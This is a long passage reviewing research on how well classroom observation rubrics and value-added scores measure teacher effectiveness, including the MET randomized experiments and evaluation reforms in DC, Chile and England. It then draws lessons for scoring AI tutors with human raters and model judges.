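Observation rubrics may leave out some of what matters for student learning. In Tanzania, Filmer and colleagues observed teachers and also tested their subject knowledge. Among teachers with weak subject knowledge, those who knew more and spent more of the lesson teaching had students with higher test scores. Among teachers with stronger knowledge, a good classroom atmosphere went with higher student scores. An observer who scores atmosphere but not subject knowledge would therefore give two classes the same credit for an atmosphere that may help one much more than the other.

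How well a teaching practice works also depends on the students in the class. In *Teacher effectiveness and classroom composition*, Aucejo, Coate and colleagues studied randomly assigned teachers and found that some practices raised math achievement more in classes with higher prior achievement, while others worked better where students were at similar levels. If a rubric gives guiding questions the same credit in every class, the correlation between its scores and student gains will average over classes where the questions help a lot and classes where they help less.

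### What the tests may leave out

State tests at the time were mostly multiple choice, while the rubrics give credit for reasoning and discussion. The MET project's supplementary tests measured conceptual understanding in math and asked for short written answers about reading passages. In English, changing the test made a large difference. The table shows how much more students gained with teachers in the top quarter on each measure than with teachers in the bottom quarter. The gains come from a different class than the one used to calculate the measure.

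| Measure used to rank teachers | State English test | Written-answer reading test |
|---|---|---|
| CLASS | 0.01 SD | 0.10 SD |
| FFT | 0.02 SD | 0.14 SD |
| PLATO | 0.04 SD | 0.16 SD |
| Gains on the state test | 0.08 SD | 0.09 SD |

On the written test, observation scores separated teachers at least as well as gains on the state test did. A district with only the state test would have concluded that the rubrics were nearly useless in English. *The Test Matters* (2014) also found that PLATO scores had a stronger link to the written test, but it used the same MET data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

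In math, the gap in student gains between the top and bottom quarters of observation scores was larger on the conceptual test than on the state test for UTOP (0.11 against 0.07 SD) and MQI (0.08 against 0.05 SD), about the same for FFT, and smaller for CLASS (0.05 against 0.10 SD).

The choice of test is a good explanation for much of the weak link between observation scores and student gains in English, but at best a partial one in math. Teachers' underlying effects on the two math tests correlated at only 0.45, so even a rubric that perfectly captured the teaching that builds conceptual understanding would correlate at only 0.45 with underlying gains on the state test. With the noise in the CLASS comparison, the observed correlation would be about 0.20, not far above the 0.17 that the project found. But such a rubric should have predicted gains on the conceptual test far better than gains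 on the state test, and none of the four rubrics did.

Teachers can get contradictory advice from the two measures, even if neither is wrong. Lynch and Chin describe a teacher who concentrates on basic skills. The students improve on a basic-skills test, but observers give the teacher low ratings for a narrow range of teaching.

Schools also want students to try hard, behave well and like being there. In math classes, students whose teachers scored in the top quarter on FFT reported 0.11 SD more effort and 0.16 SD more positive feelings about the class than students whose teachers scored in the bottom quarter. Both gaps are larger than the 0.07 SD gap in state test gains.

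Blazar (2016) found that upper-elementary teachers have large effects on students' attitudes and behavior, and that the teachers who improve one outcome are often not the ones who improve another. The practices that predicted each outcome were the ones most closely related to it. For example, teachers' mathematical errors predicted math achievement, and classroom organization predicted behavior. If good teaching consists of several partly separate skills, no single total score can correlate strongly with all the student outcomes. But estimates of teachers' effects on attitudes also have problems, and *Validating Teacher Effects on Students' Attitudes and Behaviors* (Blazar, 2018) recommends using them for decisions such as choosing a teacher's training, but not for hiring and firing.

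### Higher scores for teachers of stronger classes

Observation scores also depend on which students a teacher has. In the four districts that Whitehurst and colleagues studied, 37 percent of teachers with the highest-achieving incoming students scored in the top fifth on observations, compared with 9 percent of teachers with the lowest-achieving. Both figures would be 20 percent if scores were unrelated to students' incoming achievement. Schools may give their best teachers the strongest students, so Whitehurst and colleagues also compared the same teacher's scores at different times and found that they still rose and fell with the incoming achievement of the class.

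They suggested that the rubric was partly responsible, since the student questions that FFT requires for its top level are easier to get in a gifted class. Later evidence does not support this plausible explanation well. Steinberg and Garrett (2015), in *Classroom Context and Measured Teacher Performance*, used the classes that the MET project had assigned at random and confirmed that students' incoming achievement raises observation scores, more in English than in math. But according to eSchool News (2016), the link appeared in scores for communicating with students and engaging them, while scores for questioning and assessment were largely unrelated to achievement.

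Gill and colleagues also used the random assignment. They found that in English, teachers got lower FFT scores if their classes had more minority students or lower achievers, and lower CLASS scores if their classes had more minority students. PLATO scores showed no such effect, and math scores showed little sign of one. Some students weren't in the class they were assigned to, so the study probably understates the effects.

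None of this settles whether raters are biased, because a teacher may really teach better when the class is easier to teach. Campbell and Ronfeldt (2016), in *Observational Evaluation of Teachers*, compared classes that the same teacher taught in the same year. Ratings were lower in classes with more Black, Hispanic, male and low-performing students, and the researchers thought real differences in teaching were unlikely to explain this. In a later article, they accept that both rater bias and real differences in teaching may contribute, and that the data cannot separate the two. Hunter and Steinberg found that evaluators gave lower ratings in classes with more economically disadvantaged students, but teachers who rated themselves did not. This is consistent with rater bias, although the teachers may have been making allowances for a hard class.

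The largest study of ordinary evaluations, *Classroom Composition Affects Teacher Performance Ratings* (Delgado and Sartain, 2026), followed the same Chicago teachers in the same schools over five years. Principals and assistant principals rated the teachers, with jobs at stake. When a teacher's class was 1 SD better on an index of earlier achievement and behavior, the teacher's observation score rose by 0.07 SD and the students' ratings of the teacher rose by 0.13 SD. As a check, Delgado and Sartain tested whether a teacher's class in one year predicted that teacher's ratings in earlier or later years, and it did not.

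An effect of 0.07 SD is modest. In the raw Chicago data, among teachers whose classes were in the lowest-achieving quarter, 40 percent scored in the bottom quarter on observations and 11 percent in the top quarter. If both measures follow bell curves, that implies a correlation slightly above 0.3. So most of the raw gap in Chicago probably comes from which teachers teach which students, and comparisons like 37 percent against 9 percent overstate the effect of the class itself.

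The bias still matters for measurement because more observations won't remove it. A teacher who gets weak classes every year will keep getting slightly low scores, which will be counted in reliability calculations as a stable trait of the teacher. The bias also tends to lower the correlation between observation scores and value-added scores, since value-added scores are adjusted for students' starting points and observation scores usually aren't.

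Whitehurst and colleagues recommend adjusting observation scores for student demographics, which removed most of the pattern in their data. Delgado and Sartain found no consistent effect of demographics on overall scores once they accounted for achievement and behavior. Adjusting for classroom characteristics in Chicago would raise Black teachers' average rank by 8 percentile points relative to other teachers. An adjusted score is fairer when a district compares teachers. But if teaching is actually worse in difficult classes, the unadjusted score better describes the lessons those students got.

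### The dispute over value-added

All these correlations use value-added to measure student gains, and economists disagree about how good a measure it is. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, linked school records to tax records for more than a million children. They checked whether family advantages missing from the model inflated teachers' value-added, and whether test scores changed by the predicted amount when a teacher with high or low value-added joined or left a grade. They concluded that value-added is an essentially unbiased forecast of a teacher's effect on scores if the model includes students' earlier scores.

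The economist Jesse Rothstein disagrees. He had shown earlier that students' fifth-grade teachers predicted the students' gains in fourth grade. Those teachers can't have caused the earlier gains, so schools must sort students in ways that simple models miss. In 2017 he repeated the test of teacher moves with data from North Carolina and got the same result, but he found that the moves coincided with changes in how well prepared the students were. After adjusting for these changes, he estimated a moderate bias. Chetty and his coauthors replied that such a pattern can appear without bias, because researchers estimate value-added partly from the same earlier scores.

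The American Statistical Association's 2014 statement focuses more on how people use value-added scores than on this bias. It cautions that the scores typically measure correlation, not causation, and that a teacher's ranking can change substantially with a different model or test. It also says that most studies attribute 1 to 14 percent of the variability in test scores to teachers.

If Rothstein is right, some of what looks like a stable teacher effect comes from the students, and correcting a rubric's correlation with value-added for noise does not remove that part. The MET project allowed for this in 2012, when it wrote of "underlying" value-added and explained that it did not mean "true". If Chetty and his coauthors are right, value-added does measure teachers' effects, but only on the test used to calculate it, and another test of the same subject can rank teachers quite differently.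 Most teachers have no value-added score, so their observation scores can't be checked against gains in this way. In the districts that Whitehurst and his coauthors studied, only 22 percent of teachers had one.

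## Randomized tests of teacher measures and evaluation systems

Correlations between teachers' scores and student gains can mislead if some teachers get better students every year. Random assignment solves this problem because no teacher can expect better students than a colleague. Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues ran a test with random assignment in the second year of the MET project (*Have We Identified Effective Teachers?*, 2013).

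### Predicting the next class

In 2009–10, when schools assigned students in the usual way, Kane and colleagues collected three measures of each teacher: student gains on state tests, Framework for Teaching (FFT) scores for four videotaped lessons, and students' answers to a survey called Tripod. They adjusted all three for the students' earlier scores and backgrounds, then combined them into a prediction of how much the teacher would raise another class's scores. They chose the weights that made the prediction best match each teacher's value-added in 2008–09, so that the experiment's results would not influence it.

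Noisier measures get less weight. When only past gains were used to predict a middle school math teacher's value-added in another year, the multiplier was about one half, so a teacher whose students had gained 0.20 SD more than expected would have a predicted value-added of 0.10 SD. In middle school English the multiplier was only 0.12, so the same record would give a prediction of about 0.02 SD.

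In summer 2010, principals drew up class lists for groups of teachers who taught the same subject and grade in the same school, and analysts at the RAND Corporation randomly assigned the lists to the teachers in each group. The experiment covered 1,181 teachers in grades 4 to 8. At the end of the year, the researchers compared the differences between colleagues that the teacher measures had predicted with the actual differences in their students' scores. The slope linking the two would be 1 if a predicted advantage of 0.10 SD became an actual advantage of 0.10 SD, and 0 if the measures had only picked out teachers who usually got better students.

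The slope was 0.955, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.71 to 1.20. It was 1.04 in math and 0.70 in English, where the interval was much wider (0.28 to 1.11).

A slope near 1 means the predictions were right on average, but they can still be imprecise. Even a very noisy measure can pass this test, because the correction for noise makes its predictions differ very little from one teacher to the next. Some teachers whose predictions were in the bottom tenth had classes that gained more than those of teachers with better predictions.

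When the researchers didn't adjust for students' earlier scores and backgrounds, the slope fell to 0.23. It was 0.43 when they used raw value-added, which isn't corrected for noise, so a district that publishes raw value-added exaggerates the differences between teachers by more than a factor of two.

Teachers predicted to raise state test scores more also raised scores on the supplementary tests of conceptual math and of reading with written answers, by about 0.07 SD for every 0.10 SD of predicted gain on the state test. These results cover only the 60 percent of students who stayed in the project's classrooms.

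The experiment could not compare teachers in different schools, because nobody moved between schools. *An Evaluation of Bias in Three Measures of Teacher Quality* (Bacher-Hicks, Chin and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment by Glazerman and Protik that did move teachers between schools. That experiment's results for elementary teachers were consistent with unbiased value-added, but its middle school results were too imprecise to interpret.

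### Students who changed classes

Many students in the MET experiment didn't stay with the teacher they were randomly assigned. Some students changed schools or classes, some teachers changed grades, and some schools ignored the assignments.

| District | Students who stayed with their assigned teacher | Share of the assigned difference between teachers that reached students |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 66% | 0.74 |
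| Charlotte-Mecklenburg | 63% | 0.52 |
| Hillsborough County | 56% | 0.38 |
| New York City | 45% | 0.16 |
| Denver | 40% | −0.08 |
| Memphis | 27% | 0.28 |

The shares in the last column can be much lower than the percentages who stayed, because a student who leaves a strong teacher for the weaker teacher in the same pair cancels out one who stayed with the strong teacher. In New York, 19 percent of students moved to another teacher in the same group, compared with 3 percent in Dallas. Denver's result is indistinguishable from zero. Some groups there mixed teachers certified to teach Spanish-speaking students with teachers who weren't, so schools could not follow the lists.

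Kane and colleagues compared students by the teacher they were assigned, whether or not they stayed with that teacher. Dropping the students who moved would have undone the randomization, since parents and principals may have had reasons for the moves that also affected learning. Kane and colleagues then scaled up the result, because across all six districts a difference of 0.10 SD between assigned teachers corresponded to a difference of only 0.029 SD between the teachers students actually had. If students' scores also differed by 0.029 SD, the slope would be 1.

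This method, called instrumental variables, assumes that the draw affected students' scores only through the effectiveness of their actual teacher. Several checks supported the experiment. Teachers predicted to be more effective did not draw significantly different students, and their students were no more likely to lack an end-of-year test score. But the method estimates the effect for classes that followed the draw, so the results describe Dallas much better than Denver.

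### Choosing the weights

The combined measure in this experiment consisted mostly of past test gains. With those gains included, observation scores significantly improved the prediction only in middle school English. The slope of 0.955 is therefore strong evidence for value-added but only weak evidence for the observation rubric.

Districts can choose other weights. The MET project compared four combinations, with these results for middle school English:

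| Weight on state test gains / student survey / observations | Correlation with state test gains | Correlation with gains on the written-answer test | Reliability from year to year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% / 17% / 2% | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 50% / 25% / 25% | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 25% / 25% / 50% | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.75 |

The weights of 81, 17 and 2 percent best predicted state test gains. Past gains on a test predict future gains on the same test well, partly because they include any skill at preparing students for that test. But English gains vary a lot from year to year, so a measure that relies on them does too. Moving weight to the survey and observations made the ratings steadier but worse at predicting the state test. It hardly affected the correlation with the written test.

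The project concluded that a weight of 33 to 50 percent on state test gains was reasonable and that a lower weight was counterproductive. But the best weight depends on the subject. In elementary math, cutting the weight on gains from 85 to 25 percent lowered the combined measure's correlation with the conceptual test from 0.31 to 0.20.

Observations alone did worst. With four lessons and two trained observers, their correlations, calculated comparably to those in the table, would have been 0.14 with state test gains and 0.25 with the written test. The gap between observations alone and the best combination is large for the state test but fairly small for the written test, where the best combination reached only 0.34.

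Another argument for spreading the weight across measures is that teachers might neglect whatever an evaluation leaves out. The MET project raises this concern but couldn't test it, because its teachers were volunteers whose jobs didn't depend on the results. Adding measures also doesn't guarantee that a rating covers everything a school cares about. *Teacher Effects on Complex Cognitive Skills and Social-Emotional Competencies* (Kraft, 2019) used the same random class lists and found that teachers had large effects on complex open-ended tasks, growth mindset, grit and effort in class, but that these effects were only weakly related to the measures that evaluation systems use.

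### Observation scores on their own

Kane and colleagues also repeated their experiment with predictions from observations alone. The slope was 0.81, with a confidence interval from about 0.23 to 1.38. So observation scores identified teachers whose students learned more, but the interval is too wide to show whether the predicted differences between teachers were too large. The predicted differences were also small. Depending on grade and subject, a full point on FFT's four-point scale corresponded to 0.05 to 0.11 SD of student achievement, and few teachers' average scores are a full point apart.

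Garrett and Steinberg (2015), in *Examining Teacher Effectiveness Using Classroom Observation Scores*, drew a more cautious conclusion from the same randomized data. According to the Fordham Institute's summary, they estimated that under random assignment, students of a "proficient" teacher would gain 1.2 to 1.5 months more in math per year than students of a "basic" teacher, and no more in English. In the classes as they formed, the difference was 3.4 months in math and 3.6 in reading. They thought the true effect lay between these estimates, because students had sorted themselves, or been sorted, after the random assignment.

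The Shanker Institute's *Student Sorting And Teacher Classroom Observations* goes further and attributes the link between FFT scores and achievement largely to this sorting. That is hard to reconcile with the slope of 0.81, which comes from the random draw and would be near zero if sorting explained the whole link. But the analyses by Kane and colleagues and by Garrett and Steinberg don't conflict much in practice. Kane and colleagues adjusted FFT scores for the class and for noise before making predictions, which left small differences. Garrett and Steinberg emphasize that FFT scores correlate only modestly from one year to the next and that too many students moved for the experiment to identify effective teachers with confidence.

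The National Center for Teacher Effectiveness later ran a smaller experiment with better compliance. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues followed 66 fourth- and fifth-grade math teachers in four districts, and 71 percent of students stayed in their assigned class all year. The researchers used teachers' scores on each measure in ordinary years to predict their scores on the same measure after random assignment, including the scores raters would give them on the Mathematical Quality of Instruction (MQI).

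| Outcome after random assignment | Slope | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| State math test | 0.85 | 0.40 to 1.29 |
| MQI scores | 0.93 | 0.37 to 1.48 |
| CLASS scores | 0.88 | −0.19 to 1.94 |
| Student survey | −0.23 | −1.75 to 1.30 |

The MQI result is evidence that raters were scoring something about the teacher, and that unrecorded student traits did not explain the scores. It doesn't show that students of high-scoring teachers learned more, because the outcome was another MQI score. Neither MQI nor CLASS significantly improved predictions of gains on either of the study's math tests when those predictions already included past test gains. The journal version, *An experimental evaluation of three teacher quality measures* (2019), states in its highlights that student surveys were not predictive, but the interval is wide enough to include both no predictive value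 and perfectly unbiased prediction.

For value-added, combining this experiment with the MET experiment and an earlier one in Los Angeles gives a slope of 0.946 with a standard error of 0.098. No estimate for observations is nearly as precise, but Bacher-Hicks and colleagues cite a study from Ecuador in which schools assigned kindergarten students to teachers almost at random and teachers with higher observation scores produced larger gains.

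### What happened when school systems used the scores

A valid measure might still do nothing for students if nobody acts on it. In Cincinnati's unusually careful system, trained evaluators from outside the school scored teachers against detailed standards. Education Next's *Evaluating Teacher Effectiveness* reports that these scores predicted student gains. Taylor and Tyler (2012), in *The Effect of Evaluation on Teacher Performance*, tested whether being evaluated also made teachers better. They compared the test scores of mid-career teachers' students before, during and after the teacher's evaluation year, and found that students scored about 0.1 SD higher in math afterwards. The improvement outlasted the evaluation, so teachers weren't just trying harder while being observed. The study was not randomized, but it measured success with student tests rather than the evaluators' own scores.

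Washington, DC attached much higher stakes to its IMPACT system, which combined observations with other measures, including test gains where these existed. The district threatened low-rated teachers with dismissal and paid large bonuses to the highest-rated. *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2015) compared teachers just below the cutoff for a dismissal threat with otherwise very similar teachers just above it. The threat raised voluntary departures by 11 percentage points, and the IMPACT scores of the teachers who stayed improved by 0.27 of a standard deviation among teachers. Some of this improvement could have come from learning what the evaluators rewarded.

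Across the country, evaluation reforms had no detectable average effect on students. Bleiberg and colleagues estimated the effect by using differences in when states adopted the reforms. Their estimates rule out an average improvement in achievement as small as 0.017 SD, which is less than a month of schooling by the MET project's conversion. They also found little evidence that more rigorous systems did better. They suggest several possible reasons, including political opposition, limited district capacity, and the failure to raise pay to make up for lower job security and satisfaction.

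This result comes from a test of whole reforms, which included training, paperwork and personnel rules as well as rubrics, so it does not show that the scores were invalid. A good measure could fail to help if principals had no time for feedback or if districts never used the ratings.

Ratings in ordinary use were also much more generous than principals' private opinions. *Revisiting The Widget Effect* (Kraft and Gilmour, 2017) covers ratings from 24 states that had reformed their evaluation systems. In the vast majority of these states, fewer than 1 percent of teachers got the lowest rating, much as before the reforms. In one urban district, evaluators believed that more than three times as many of their teachers were below proficient as they gave that rating.

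Stakes can't fully explain the high ratings, since ratings were just as high when evaluation was a formality. But a principal who gives a low rating has to document it, face the teacher every day and perhaps find a replacement, all of which are good reasons to give a higher one. When principals move weak teachers up to "proficient" and leave the other ratings unchanged, the district can no longer tell from the ratings who needs help.

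Test gains can also become less trustworthy when teachers are under pressure to raise scores. Kane and colleagues excluded the 1 percent of teachers with the highest value-added from their main analysis because earlier research in Chicago had found signs of cheating in some classrooms with very large gains.

### Better teaching and better scores

In an experiment in 82 English secondary schools, teachers observed and scored lessons taught by others in the same school, with almost no stakes attached. *Teacher peer observation and student test scores* (Burgess, Rawal and Taylor, 2021) reports that students in the treatment schools scored 0.07 SD higher on math and English exams than students in the control schools.

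The official evaluation of the same trial, by the National Foundation for Educational Research, found no effect on these exams. Tes' *Lesson observations 'make no difference to pupils' results'* reports that teachers were supposed to complete at least three 20-minute observations over two years, but many did not. Burgess argued in Schools Week that the "treated" schools had barely received the treatment, and that schools which did carry out observations saw sizeable gains. Those schools may be better run, so their gains are weak evidence that the observations helped. The later paper reports its gain for the treatment schools, which is a better comparison, but the effect is still uncertain because it appears in one analysis of the trial and not in the other.

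If the gain is real, it probably didn't come from accurate scores. The researchers assigned some teachers only to observe, and these teachers' students gained as well, perhaps more than the students of the teachers they watched. Nobody scored the observers, so they must have learned from watching, from using the rubric or from talking to colleagues. Suggesting twice as many observations made little difference, although more observations should make a score more reliable.

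In Chile, teachers' evaluation scores rose a great deal, but their students' learning did not. Ainsworth and de Barros (2026), in *Evaluation Scores and Student Learning under Compulsory Teacher Re-Evaluation*, studied a 2011 law that required teachers rated "basic", the second-lowest of four levels, to repeat their evaluation after two years instead of four. The rating had some validity to begin with, since students of "basic" teachers had lower test scores and reported weaker teaching practices. Teachers who repeated the evaluation raised their scores by about one standard deviation, far more than regression to the mean would produce.

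To find out whether students benefited, Ainsworth and de Barros compared changes among "basic" teachers with changes among higher-rated teachers, whom the law didn't affect. They ruled out an average gain above 0.04 SD. The law raised the share of "basic" teachers who were back in evaluation after two years by 59 percentage points, so even if the entire effect came from the teachers it brought back, their students gained at most about 0.07 SD (0.04 / 0.59). In the year teachers learned they would have to repeat the evaluation, their students did slightly worse, by 0.055 SD.

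The format of the evaluation may explain some of this. A portfolio made up 60 percent of the score. It consisted of a written description of an eight-hour unit and a video of one lesson that the teacher knew about in advance. Teachers could improve both without changing what they did on other days. Students' reports of their teachers' practices didn't improve either, which suggests that ordinary lessons stayed much the same.

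### Which designs held up

For ranking teachers within a school, the best-tested design is a combined measure that includes past student gains, adjusts for students' earlier scores and corrects for noise. The MET project also recommends averaging several years of data, letting teachers correct errors in their class lists, and using more than one certified observer. Observations alone give a much weaker ranking, which is a serious limitation because most teachers have no value-added score. A district can still use observations to choose a group of teachers for extra support, because a mistake there leads to unnecessary coaching rather than the end of a career.

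Helping teachers improve may not require a good ranking. Value-added scores can show that a teacher's students gained less than expected, but only an observer can describe what happened in the lesson. The most encouraging results came from trained evaluators in Cincinnati and, less certainly, from teachers who observed each other in England. These systems are very different, and their success doesn't identify a single feature that other schools could copy. But both studies judged teachers' improvement by their students' exam results. This matters because Chile's law would have looked like the most successful program if it had been judged by evaluation scores alone.

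## What teacher evaluation predicts for scoring AI tutors

Most sources of error in observation scores for teachers have a counterpart when a person or a model judge (a language model acting as a rater) scores an AI tutor.

| Classroom | AI tutor | Possible effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | The tutor: a model version plus its instructions | The difference that the score should detect |
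| Lesson | Conversation, including the problem that starts it | Some topics give a tutor more chances to ask questions |
| Students in the class | The student, real or simulated | A student who explains their thinking is easier to diagnose |
| Observer | Human rater or model judge, with the judge's instructions | A judge may be harsh with every tutor, or favor one tutor's style |
| Rubric item | Rubric item | A good impression on one item may raise the others |
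| Chance | Random variation in replies and in a model judge's scores | The same tutor may ask a question on one run and give the answer on the next |

How to treat the first row depends on what the score is for. A school buying a product wants a score for that product, including its instructions. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about the underlying model has to treat the instructions as a source of error and try several versions of them. The same choice arises for judges. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives an example with simulated data in which three model judges score language learners' writing. The reliability of their average score is 0.98 if the conclusions apply only to those three judges, but 0.93 if they apply to any capable model used as a judge.

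Students affect the scores their teachers receive. Education Week (2016) reports that in Steinberg and Garrett's study, English teachers' scores rose by about a third of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of their students' incoming achievement. A tutoring conversation usually has only one student, so that student's effect on the score isn't averaged with anyone else's. A tutor can diagnose a mistake much more easily when the pupil writes "I added the tops and the bottoms" than when the pupil writes "idk".

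The best tutor for one student may also be wrong for another. *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (2026) compared response styles in students' conversations about programming. The best and worst styles differed by only 0.017 on the study's effectiveness score for conceptual questions from students with little confusion, but by 0.203 for students under high cognitive load. Chance explains part of any gap between the highest and lowest of several estimates. Still, a benchmark with mostly calm, articulate students could easily miss differences that matter to struggling ones.

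### A ceiling that more conversations cannot raise

Suppose every tutor faces the same starting situations and the same judges. General harshness then drops out, as it did when the same raters scored every teacher, and the reliability of the ranking is

T / (T + TC/n<sub>c</sub> + TJ/n<sub>j</sub> + E/n<sub>s</sub>),

where T is the variance between tutors, TC reflects tutors doing better in some conversations than others, TJ reflects judges favoring particular tutors, and E is the remaining error. The n's are the numbers of conversations, judges and total scores. With one judge and unlimited conversations, reliability reaches only T / (T + TJ). Repeated visits from a single principal in Hillsborough had a similar ceiling.

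Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated this ceiling from 350,000 judgments of AI systems on general chat benchmarks. The ceiling was 0.80 on MT-Bench, 0.83 on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.92 on Arena-Hard with judges drawn from six current models. Adding a weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate lowered the three ceilings to 0.60, 0.71 and 0.79. A reliability figure therefore means little unless researchers say which judges it covers.

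A ceiling of 0.80 implies that TJ is about a quarter of T, so a second judge would raise the ceiling to about 0.89. Asking judges to choose the better of two replies, instead of scoring each from 0 to 5, raised the ceiling more, to 0.99, though this test covered only 11 systems. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first, so researchers need to show each pair in both orders. A school also can't learn from a comparison whether either tutor is good enough.

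### Five predictions

If the analogy with teacher evaluation holds, scores from a few conversations will not generalize to others. One lesson was a weak basis for judging a teacher, and single replies may be noisier. In Anand's data, lasting differences between systems accounted for only 4 to 5 percent of the variation in scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, although one reply is a much smaller sample than one lesson. Adak and colleagues also cite evidence that tutors told to write at a particular language level drift away from it over long conversations. The prediction that scores will not generalize would be wrong if tutors ranked in nearly the same order on, say, ten conversations as on several hundred new ones.

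Raters should also agree more about surface features than about judgment calls. Two people can easily agree on whether a reply contains the answer 5/6, but they will probably agree less on whether a question about 1/2 is too hard for this pupil. A fair test has to correct for chance agreement, and it needs human raters because model judges can agree with each other when they share a bias. Kishore built a preference for longer answers into the simulated judges. Each judge's repeated scores agreed closely, and the judges' average matched human raters at least as well as the humans matched each other. Only a separate check of scores against length revealed the bias. In tutoring, such a bias could favor replies that explain too much.

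The third prediction is that scores on separate criteria will reflect one general impression, as they largely did for teachers on FFT. *Geist in the Machine* (2026) reports that a 14-dimension rubric for AI tutors, with dimensions proposed by a language model, measured fewer independent qualities than it listed. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found that model judges' scores on different aspects of classroom teaching were more strongly correlated than experts' scores. But Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 model judges score 2,377 student essays and found no credible evidence that this "halo" effect was stronger than among trained people. Asking for each criterion in a separate call halved the effect.

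As with teachers, scores on different criteria may also correlate because a good tutor is good at several things, but with an AI tutor researchers can test this directly. They can edit a reply so that it gives away the answer but is otherwise unchanged, then check whether its scores for warmth and accuracy also fall.

Ranking AI tutors by rubric score should give a different order from ranking them by how much their students learn. Teachers' observation scores correlated with math gains at about 0.35 after correction for noise. If the same were true of AI tutors and both measures followed bell curves, the higher-scoring of two tutors would produce more learning about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The correlation could be stronger if the tutors differ a lot, for example if some constantly make arithmetic errors. A trial of a few products can't settle how strong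 it is, because with five tutors a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

Finally, rubric scores will become a worse guide to how much students learn once developers train tutors on them. Teachers' evaluation scores rose in Chile without a detectable gain for students, and training can adjust a model to a rubric over thousands of replies. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that a popular benchmark can lose value even without such training, because researchers keep whichever methods score well on it. The prediction fails if training on a rubric also raises students' unaided test scores by about as much as the link between rubric scores and test scores before training would suggest.

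### Where the analogy breaks down

Researchers can stop a tutoring conversation just after the pupil writes 2/5, give the same transcript to twenty AI tutors, and compare their next replies. No district can compare teachers this way, with each one responding to the same pupil at the same point. But a real pupil can respond to only one of those replies without being influenced by the others. To compare whole conversations from the same starting point, researchers need a simulated student, and the quality of the comparison then depends on how closely the simulation matches a real pupil.

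Random assignment is also easier with AI tutors than with teachers. Many students in the MET experiment left their assigned teacher, but software can keep each student with one tutor throughout the study. Students can still ignore that tutor or open another chatbot. Because one tutor may serve millions of students, scoring thousands of conversations costs very little per student.

Repetition removes only the error that varies from one run to the next. In Kishore's simulated example, scoring each response five times with one judge and one set of instructions raised reliability from 0.74 to 0.78. Four scores from two judges, each with two versions of the instructions, gave 0.88. A repeated judgment may also be a stored copy of an earlier response instead of a new run. Anand found that this was at first true of 99.8 percent of the repeated judgments, which would have made the judges look perfectly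 consistent.

Adding judges doesn't always add independent opinions. Human observers who have never met can share a bias, but models trained on similar text seem more likely to. In Anand's test of five openly available judges, models from different families disagreed roughly twice as much as models from the same family. Several judges from one company may therefore be a poor substitute for judges from several companies.

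A teacher also remains recognizably the same person through the school year, while a company can replace the model behind a tutor overnight. The model that judges the tutor can change too. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges, each pair from the same company, and found that harshness changed in every pair, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. If a tutor's score rises after an update to both models, nobody can tell from the score alone whether the tutor improved or the judge became more lenient. Re-scoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five changes. A tutoring benchmark could re-score a fixed set of conversations to detect changes in the judge, and it would need to retest the tutor after each change to the tutor's model or instructions.

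### What a validity argument requires

These designs make scores more dependable, but they don't establish what the scores mean. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow a four-level framework from the social sciences. The first level is the broad idea, here good tutoring with all its competing meanings. The second is an explicit definition that names what to observe, for example that the tutor gives no final answer before the student has tried. The third is the instrument, including the rubric, the raters and the rule for combining scores. The fourth is the scores.

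Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often jump from the first level to the third. When two tutoring rubrics built this way rank the same tutors differently, it is hard to know whether their designers disagree about what good teaching is or the raters applied one rubric badly. An explicit definition of good teaching would also let teachers and parents debate it without understanding the scoring software.

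In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) separate what researchers can measure directly from abstract qualities to work out what evidence a claim needs. How often a tutor withholds the answer is directly measurable, so researchers mainly have to show that the conversations cover the relevant cases and, if the claim extends to other settings, that the result holds there. If they use this measure to make a claim about exam results, they must also show that it predicts those results.

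The claim "This tutor is patient" is harder to support because patience is abstract. The scores should agree with other measures of patience and not simply track politeness or response length. Wallach and colleagues would also ask about the consequences of measuring patience. For example, a rubric that rewards questions might lead developers to build tutors that never explain anything.

AI benchmarks often lack evidence of validity. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4 percent offered some, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Of the benchmarks that defined what they measured, almost half used a contested definition. The review covers work up to 2024, so newer benchmarks may do better.

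Measuring students instead of tutors has the same problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency or verbosity without improving the skill in question. If students write the final essay with the tutor still open, a better essay is weak evidence that they learned to write.

### Good conduct apart from test scores

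The main objection to rubric scores so far has been that they may not predict learning, but some people would reply that they don't always have to. The education scholars Gary Fenstermacher and Virginia Richardson distinguish "good" teaching from "successful" teaching. A blog post shared by NEPC, an education policy center at the University of Colorado, uses their distinction to argue that good teaching does not automatically lead to learning. On this view, a tutor that invents a source or praises a wrong answer has taught badly even if this doesn't lower the student's test score.

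The case for withholding answers is more mixed. With graded homework, a school has reason to withhold them whether or not doing so raises test scores. If the tutor does the work, the teacher can't find out what the student can do, and students who did their own work are at a disadvantage. With ungraded practice, the usual reason for withholding the answer is that the struggle helps students learn. If trials showed that students learned just as much from seeing the answer, with less frustration, making them wait would be hard to justify. Adak and colleagues note that keeping to a limit on help is not in itself evidence that the learner benefits.

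A school could therefore reasonably reject a tutor that writes graded essays without waiting for a trial of its effect on learning.

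## Rubric benchmarks for AI tutors and their human raters

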